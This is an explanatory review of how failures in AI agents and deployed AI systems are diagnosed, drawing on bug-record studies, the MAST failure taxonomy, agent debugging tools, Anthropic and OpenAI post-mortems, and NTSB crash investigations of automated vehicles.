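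| | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Effect of the bug** | | |
| Crash | 60.6% | 47.0% |
| Complete but incorrect output | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| Failure with no warning or log entry | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Not stated | 6.6% | 27.0% |
| **Type of bug** | | |
| Mistake in the program's logic | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| Mistake in a prompt | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Task that the chosen model cannot do | 5.9% | 2.3% |

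Crashes are again the most common effect, and most of the bugs are in code, settings or libraries. Incorrect output is more prominent than in the framework records, as expected from people who look at what their agents produce.

Islam and colleagues attribute only 2.2% of the Stack Overflow bugs to data formats, compared with 28.0% in the study by Shah and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from how they define the category. Islam and colleagues count only data going into or out of the language model, and they have a separate category for calling a function with the wrong type of data. Shah and colleagues count mismatches between any two components. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for agent software in general.

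Islam and colleagues also tested whether an agent could diagnose the bugs. The agent, which could search documentation and forums, read posts from the Hugging Face forums and labelled features such as the bug's type, cause and effect. Its labels matched a person's 39.4% of the time when it saw only the original post, and 59.3% when it also saw the replies that contained the solution. The models tested are now old, but the gap suggests that a description of a failure often lacks the information needed to find the fault. The cause listed in a bug record may have become clear only after somebody found a fix.

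Faults that programmers can correct may still be hard for coding agents. Islam and colleagues cite an experiment in which three coding agents resolved 0.67% to 3.33% of issues from agent projects, compared with 18% to 32% of issues from conventional software. Current coding agents are far more capable, so these rates are out of date.

### Failures as they appear in the runs

Other researchers study failed runs to learn what went wrong, whether or not a fix is known. The best-known taxonomy of this kind is MAST, which Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues published in 2025. Experts read 150 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, described the problems they saw, and grouped those problems into 14 *failure modes*. They refined the definitions until independent annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. A language model then applied the labels to more than 1,600 runs from seven systems.

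| Group | Share of labelled problems | Most common modes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against their own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

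Changed dependencies, the second most common root cause in the bug records studied by Shah and colleagues, don't appear in this table. Almost everything in the table would fall under the 6.8% of faults in which an agent behaved wrongly.

A failure mode describes behaviour that may not have caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to both failed and successful runs of three newer models. With Kimi-K2, incorrect checks occurred in 83% of failed runs but also in 43% of successful ones. The figures were 66% and 14% for Gemini-3-Flash, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect checks are clearly associated with failure, but a developer who finds one in a failed run can't assume that correcting it would have made the run succeed.

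The shares also depend on how the systems studied were built. In the systems behind MAST, the agents shared a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private information and may work for different people. It found no counterpart to three of the MAST modes: losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation, and repeating steps, which was the most common mode in MAST.

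Besides labelling failures, Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two systems without changing the language model. One was ChatDev, a team of agents that write software in roles such as programmer and chief technology officer. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. Changing the structure so that the team kept working until the chief technology officer agent judged the reviews satisfactory raised it to 40.6%. On mathematics problems, either a better prompt or a new structure raised the success rate of a system built with AG2 and GPT-4o from about 84% to about 89%.

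These results suggest that some failures came from prompts and harnesses that developers could improve. The ChatDev evidence is weaker than it looks, because its percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32. If each task ran only once, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 8 and 13 about 30% of the time. Even the best version failed most of the tasks, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that many failures need more complex solutions.

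### Why the two pictures differ

In the bug records, most failures in agent systems seem to come from ordinary faults, while in the collections of failed runs, most seem to come from how agents behave. Both impressions depend heavily on how the researchers collected their evidence.

Shah and colleagues kept only issues with some sign that the project had resolved them. This makes sense in a study of faults, since an accepted fix is the best evidence that a fault existed. But this rule leaves out failures that nobody managed to trace to a fault and failures that no fault caused.

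The filtering also removed user mistakes, feature requests, and reports that nobody could reproduce. In conventional software, a report that nobody can reproduce may well be a misunderstanding. But an agent that gives a wrong answer in one run out of ten will also produce reports that a maintainer can't reproduce in two or three attempts. The filter therefore removes many of the real failures that are hardest to trace. Shah and colleagues don't report how many entries they dropped because nobody could reproduce them.

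Many wrong answers are never reported. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any clear error signal. People notice immediately when a program crashes, but someone who asks when the bridge opened and gets "1931" has no reason to complain unless they already know the right date.

Closed bug reports can greatly overstate the share of failures that are crashes. Suppose the archive system fails 1,000 times in a month, with 50 crashes and 950 wrong answers. Users report most of the crashes, and the developers trace and fix 40. Few users notice the wrong answers, and the developers trace and fix only 10. Crashes then make up 80% of the closed reports but only 5% of the failures.

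Collections of failed runs have the opposite bias. Researchers have to install the system and get it working before they can record a run, so they have already dealt with any missing library or rejected setting, and these faults don't appear among the failed runs. The counts also differ, because a bug record normally lists a fault once, even if it spoils thousands of runs, while a collection of runs counts each of them separately.

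The same failure can appear under different names in bug records and in collections of failed runs. In one AutoGen case, an agent kept running because the harness code that should have ended the run was faulty. Someone who read only the trace would see the behaviour but not the fault, and would probably label it "not recognising when to stop" and blame the agent. Some of the 12.4% of problems with that label in MAST may therefore be ordinary bugs, and others may come from a model that ignored a clear instruction.

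For these reasons, researchers can't use either kind of study to estimate what share of all failures traces back to code. They would need a random sample of all failures in a working system, including wrong answers that nobody reported. They would then have to look for a fix for each one and test it on repeated runs.

The bug records show that developers of agent software regularly trace failures to a fault and correct it, so traceability is not entirely lost. The records can't show how often developers try to trace a failure and don't succeed.

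### What developers say about debugging agents

*XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people who work with multi-agent systems at one multinational company. Seven were developers, two were research scientists, two were specialists in other fields and one was a manager. The group is too small to show how common any problem is, but the interviews describe the work in concrete detail.

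One interviewee described outputs that were sometimes well formatted and sometimes useless, and said that "it's impossible to reproduce" them. The interviewee's team processes one agent's output a little in ordinary code, then passes it to another agent. When the result is wrong, they struggle to tell "whether the agent is wrong or our code logic is wrong", and end up rechecking everything repeatedly. When agents and code are mixed in this way, the fault may be a simple one in the code, but the developer can't assume so, and the agent's varying output makes it harder to check.

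One developer sometimes waits ten minutes for a whole run to finish just to check a fix. Another watches four servers in separate windows to see where errors occur, and could not do the same for 50 agents. A third said that fixing one issue often causes unpredictable problems in new uses of the system, as one would expect if the components are entangled or if several behaviours depend on the same prompt.

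The interviewees used or wanted some of the oldest debugging methods in programming. One added print statements by hand, which are lines of code that display what the program is doing. Another wanted breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen place so that the developer can inspect it. With a breakpoint between two agents, the developer could check that everything had worked so far before the next agent started. A third wanted to run each agent separately, much as programmers test individual parts of ordinary software.

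### Breakpoints and stepping for agents

Hutter and Pradel (2026) built *AgentStepper*, a tool of this kind for agents that write and repair software. A conventional debugger can pause an agent's harness, but it shows low-level details such as how the code contacts the model. AgentStepper instead pauses before and after each request to the model and each use of a tool. At each pause, the developer can read and edit the prompt, reply, tool call or result before letting the agent continue. The tool also saves a copy of the agent's project after every tool call, so the developer can see what each step changed. Connecting it to three existing agents required changing only 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

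To test AgentStepper, Hutter and Pradel recruited 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates. Half used the tool, and the other half read ordinary logs in a text editor. All the participants answered 14 questions about one run, then had 12 minutes to find a fault in each of two other agents. The researchers excluded one person in the AgentStepper group from the fault-finding tasks because that person had previous experience with those agents.

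| | Ordinary logs | AgentStepper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on questions about a run | 64% | 67% |
| Faults found | 2 of 12 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

People who used AgentStepper understood a run about as well as those who didn't, but they found far more of the faults. In one task, a fault in the code of RepairAgent, an agent that fixes bugs, prevented a change it had suggested to a program, but the agent received a message that the change had succeeded. The log contained that message, while AgentStepper showed that the project's files had not changed.

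Hutter and Pradel describe the improvement as statistically significant for both fault-finding tasks, but the evidence for this is weak. On each task, one of six people using the logs found the fault, compared with three of five using AgentStepper. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 20% of the time. Combining the two tasks lowers this to about 5%, if we treat each person's two attempts as independent. The result is promising, but a larger study could easily find a smaller effect.

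The experiment also didn't test the tool's ability to pause or edit a live run. Participants examined runs that had already finished, so the benefit came from better records and summaries. The study therefore supports the view that developers often lack good tools. But both faults were in ordinary code, so it doesn't show whether breakpoints help when there is no faulty line to find.

In the archive system, a breakpoint before the writer's step would let the developer see the three passages, remove the one about the old bridge and continue. Stepping through a single run like this can settle what happened and why in a conventional program, but with an agent, as in the replay experiments, one success may be luck. The developer still has to use repeated runs to test the guess that the passage caused the failure.

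### Repeated evaluation in place of diagnosis

Developers can also improve a system without finding out why any particular run failed. They change a prompt, run the system on a set of examples, and keep the change if the results improve. One person interviewed for *XAGEN* wanted to track whether each version was "better or not, what worked and what didn't", and to learn from that history. Judging the results is often the hard part. At this person's company, specialists in search engines check outputs by hand because the team has no automatic way to do it.

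Wang and colleagues built their tool, XAGEN, partly around this way of working. It draws the agents and their tasks as a flowchart. After each task, a language model judges the output against the task's goal and gives reasons, and the flowchart displays each task's average score over past runs. Eight people tried XAGEN on two deliberately flawed systems and preferred it to ordinary logs combined with a commercial monitoring tool. Some copied the model's criticism into the prompt they were editing, which may well improve the next output but doesn't identify what caused the previous one. The study measured participants' opinions, not whether they found problems faster or made better corrections.

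Huo and colleagues describe similar habits among teams that test agents. Teams choose difficult examples, read a sample of traces and decide what failure rate they will accept. They have no agreed standard for when they have tested enough. Developers often inspect traces while debugging but rarely turn what they learn into automatic tests, partly because the software that records traces is separate from the software that runs tests. In conventional programming, a test for each corrected fault is an important safeguard against its return, and a team that only reads its traces may have to discover the same problem again.

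Huo and colleagues also recommend trying to rescue a failed task before passing it to a person or undoing its effects. The agent can reflect on its mistake and try again, or restart from the step where it went wrong. In the experiments by Luan and colleagues, reflection did no better than simply starting again. Retrying makes sense if the user needs an answer now, but a successful retry can hide a fault that will affect the next user, so Huo and colleagues advise teams to log the original error and the outcome of each rescue attempt.

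The more a single failure matters, the less evaluation can replace diagnosis. If the archive system gets 2% of its dates wrong, its developers can reasonably accept that rate while working to lower it. If an agent sells 1,000 shares when a customer asked to sell $1,000 worth, the company will want to know what happened in that run, even if the agent handled the previous 10,000 orders correctly.

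## Post-mortems of deployed systems

When a deployed system fails badly, or enough of its users complain, the organisation that runs it may publish a *post-mortem*, an account of what went wrong and how investigators found out. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed post-mortems since 2025, and US officials have long published them for road accidents. The investigators had no labelled answers to check their conclusions against, and the companies' systems kept changing while they worked.

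### Three faults behind Claude's worse answers in 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. By late August they had become more frequent and more persistent, so the company investigated and found three separate faults.

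The earliest was a routing error. Anthropic ran separate servers for very long inputs of up to a million tokens, and from 5 August some ordinary requests went to them by mistake. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers made this much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Among customers who used Claude through Google's cloud service, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests. Routing was also "sticky", as Kellogg (2025) points out in *Anthropic full postmortem*, so a session that had gone to the wrong server kept going there. One person could therefore have repeated problems with Claude while a colleague noticed none, so conflicting user reports could both be accurate.

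The misconfigured servers produced a more recognisable symptom. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes answers containing odd characters or broken code.

The remaining fault was in the compiler that prepared code for Google's TPU chips. Before picking a token, the server narrows the choice to the most probable ones, a step called top-k. Anthropic used a fast, approximate version of this step, which, when compiled for these chips, sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on irrelevant details, such as which operations ran just before or after top-k and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. A workaround from the previous December had accidentally hidden the fault.

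Engineers confirmed the compiler fault in the classical way, with a short program that reproduced it. The program gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so the top-k instructions were sound. Anthropic sent the program to the compiler's developers and switched to the exact version of top-k. It also moved some calculations to the more precise FP32 format, which slightly reduced efficiency.

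Anthropic normally checks new versions with benchmarks, safety tests and a trial release to a small group, but none of these caught the problems in time. Repairs took more than two weeks. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* dates the correction of the server settings to 2 September and the main routing fix to 4 September. The routing fix reached Google's cloud service on 16 September and Amazon's on 18 September. Engineers resolved the compiler problem for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 12 September that the fault behind its second issue had also affected the older Opus 3.

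None of these faults was in the model, but a developer who saw only the answers would probably have blamed the model, because all three faults made a learned component look less capable than it was.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The following spring, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

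| Change | In effect | Models affected | Effect on users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| Caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The agent forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Code quality fell |

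Only the effort and caching changes overlapped in time, but together the three changes looked like one long, vague decline. Users who had set the effort level by hand did not notice the new default, and those who never left a session idle for an hour never triggered the caching bug. Someone affected by all three changes would have seen the agent get worse in early March and again in late March, improve in two stages in April, and then get worse once more. The complaints therefore had no common starting date, model or symptom. Anthropic began looking into them in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or through its own staff's use of the product.

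The company quickly confirmed that its programming interface and the servers running the models were unaffected. Developers who sent requests directly to the same models got normal results, so the cause had to be in the harness.

#### The lower default effort

The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before answering. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks, so the company made it the default and announced the change inside the product. After complaints from users, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users left it at medium. On 7 April the company reversed the decision.

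The software had worked as intended throughout. Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff" because users said they would rather have better answers by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. The change was therefore a fault only in the broad sense used by Avižienis and colleagues, which requires someone to judge what counts as a fault.

#### The caching bug

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. To save computation, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of recent conversations, called a cache, and delete it after a period of inactivity. When a user returns after more than an hour, the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to reduce this processing by removing old reasoning once, when the user returned.

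Instead, after one long break, the code removed older reasoning on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. A message sent while the agent was using a tool counted as a new turn, so the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current action. It kept working with less and less record of why. Anthropic thinks the bug also caused separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly, because repeatedly changing the conversation made the cached copies useless.

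This ordinary bug behaved the same way every time, yet it got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests include. Even a test that resumed an idle session would have passed if it checked only the next request, because one removal was intended. The symptom was also a matter of degree, since any agent is sometimes forgetful and a forgetful agent still produces code.

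Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One, on handling queued messages, ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its automated code reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This suggests that newer models could catch more faults of this kind before release, although the test covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about.

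#### The line in the prompt

Opus 4.7 tends to write long answers, so before releasing it, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality.

During the investigation, engineers used *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system to measure what it contributes. They removed individual lines from the prompt and tested each change on a broader set of evaluations than before. On one evaluation, the length limit lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the line in its release of 20 April, four days after adding it.

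No single conversation could have revealed an effect of this size. By the formula used earlier for replays, detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 attempts with each version of the prompt. When one evaluation out of many shows a drop, the drop may also be noise, though that is less likely here because two models showed the same drop. Removing the line had little downside, so Anthropic did not need to be certain.

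Anthropic says the line lowered quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing lines one at a time can detect such a combination if every part of it is necessary, because removing any part then restores quality. It would miss two lines that each do the same harm alone, because removing either one leaves the other in place. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this prompt.

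### Why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

In the Claude cases, engineers could restore the old behaviour by undoing a change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harder problem, a habit that the company's models had learned in training.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked it for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time. References to the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

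Sorting the answers by the users' settings gave the first strong clue. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a setting that instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic, accounted for only 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions per answer were about 78 times as common with the setting as without it. If the model had picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across settings.

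OpenAI suspected its *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which the model writes many answers, a reward signal scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. With help from its coding agent, Codex, the company compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

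This explained the goblins under the Nerdy setting but not those elsewhere, since training applied that reward only when the setting was on. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. A model uses the same numerical parameters whatever its instructions, so a habit rewarded under one setting can spread to the others. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, in which some of the model's rewarded answers became examples for later training and made the habit stronger. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

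Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 reduced mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never had the setting but mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also added an instruction to Codex's prompt telling GPT-5.5 to avoid goblins, which suppresses the behavior without removing it.

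The diagnosis is plausible and several kinds of evidence support it, but it has not had the most direct test, which would be to train two models that differ only in the Nerdy reward and compare how often they mention goblins. The comparison of scores also leaves some doubt, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways. Scoring each answer twice, once as written and once with "goblin" replaced by a plainer word, would show whether the reward favoured the word itself. Either way, the reward contained no obvious mistake, since it was supposed to favour playful language and did.

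### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system built by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system had recorded its classifications, predictions and planned actions, and Uber gave the investigators a playback of the data.

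| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
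| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system detected her in plenty of time. But whenever it reclassified her, it stopped using its record of her past positions. Without that record it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road, so it treated her as stationary or assumed that she would travel along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

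The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its designers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking that hard could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

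The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and each part behaved as specified. The effect of repairing one part depended on the others, as a rough calculation shows. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres from the woman when the system first classified her as a bicycle, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left enough room. Removing the one-second delay would have helped much less. The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began, and immediate braking within the limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Immediate braking at full power would have stopped the car or very nearly so. The delay and the braking limits were entangled, in the sense used earlier for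 learned components.

The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two radar systems would interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Volvo's system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This resembles the replay experiments, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

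The NTSB does not assign blame, but it determines a "probable cause". In this case it named the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and it listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber's engineers changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable. They also made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's system was driving. They could make these repairs without knowing why the classification kept changing.

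### Investigations that left questions open

A later inquiry shows how much the Uber investigators depended on their recordings. On 3 March 2024, a Ford using the company's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, hit a stopped car in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, and two people died. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the forward camera detected no threat. The software that combined camera and radar data detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before the impact, but with too little confidence to request braking. The investigators consider it most likely that only the radar had detected the car, and that the designers did not want emergency braking to rely on radar alone because of false alarms.

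The investigators could not be sure, because the BlueCruise module had saved only two seconds of data. Another car had swerved around the stopped one shortly before, and they could not tell when it changed lanes or how long it had blocked the view. The NTSB still identified several causes. It attributed the crash mainly to the driver, who was drunk and probably using a phone. It also criticised Ford for failing to integrate its speed-management system properly with BlueCruise, which allowed the car to drive far above the speed limit through a work zone.

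In another case, it is still unclear whether the repair worked. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms extended. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo described this as a defect that it had corrected in all the affected cars by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator wants to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

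Most of the incidents came after the update, but the update may still have had some effect. The cars may have been driving more, or schools may have been reporting more carefully. Some later incidents may also have had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. The incident would look the same as the original defect to an onlooker, but changing the driving software alone might not prevent it.

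### Automating the inquiry

Investigations like these take experienced people days or months. Google has released a program called AQuA that is meant to automate part of the work. According to InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA) to Diagnose Production AI Agent* (2026), it analyses sessions from a deployed agent, checks whether a suspected failure pattern recurs, and looks for the cause in a saved copy of the source code that was running at the time. Using that copy avoids a problem Anthropic's engineers ran into when the version they were testing differed from the one their users had.

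Developers changed the agent's prompts and replayed 32 sessions. The agent bypassed seat selection in 2 sessions, down from 15, and left out a dietary preference in none, down from 7. If both sets of 32 were independent samples, chance would produce differences this large about once in 2,000 comparisons for seat selection and once in 100 for dietary preferences. As in the earlier replay experiments, a fair test also needs replays with the old prompts. The example supports using AQuA for frequent failures that a clearer instruction can prevent. It doesn't show that the program could find something like the caching bug, which appeared only after an hour's break and disappeared in most test sessions.

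### Where the causes lay

The causes in these cases range from a few lines of code to a design in which no part malfunctioned.

| Where the cause lay | Examples | How developers repaired it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Claude's routing error and compiler fault; Claude Code's caching bug | Corrected or replaced the code |
| A setting | Claude's misconfigured servers; Claude Code's default effort | Restored the old setting |
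| A sentence in a prompt | Claude Code's length limit | Removed it |
| A training signal | The reward for the Nerdy personality | Removed the reward and filtered the data for later models; added a prompt instruction for the current one |
| An interaction of parts | Uber's classification, prediction and braking; Ford's speed management and hands-free driving | In Uber's case, changed several parts |

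The boundaries are not sharp. Anthropic places its caching bug at the intersection of three systems, and its length limit did harm in combination with other prompt lines. Where the cause lies still matters a great deal in practice. Anthropic's engineers could undo a setting or a prompt line in one release and expect the old behaviour to return. OpenAI could not do that with GPT-5.5, because the new model had already learned the habit in training by the time OpenAI found the reward behind it.

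Five of the six causes found in the two Claude investigations were in code or settings, partly because both investigations began with a decline in performance. Something had recently changed, and a company keeps records of its changes. If a model had always been poor at some task, there would be no better earlier version to compare it with and no change to undo.

Published post-mortems, like closed bug reports, are mostly about solved cases, because people rarely write up a problem they couldn't explain. Companies also choose which investigations to describe. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's remark that "we don't typically share this level of technical detail", and Kellogg thought this much detail was the least the company owed its users. Government investigators publish unresolved questions more readily, as the Ford and Waymo cases show. These cases therefore show that people can trace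 some failures of deployed AI systems, including failures that at first looked like random variation, but not what proportion they can trace.

Anthropic and OpenAI also explained a change in how often something happened across many users, rather than a single bad answer. Suppose that Claude normally answered 10% of requests badly, and that going to the wrong server raised this to 20%. In the hour when 16% of requests went to the wrong server, 11.6% of all answers would have been bad, and the routing error would have caused only about one in seven of them. Even if a user's records proved that a bad answer had come from the wrong server, there would be a 50% chance that the right server would have answered badly too. The Uber investigators did explain a single event, but they had a detailed recording of the whole trip and took 20 months.
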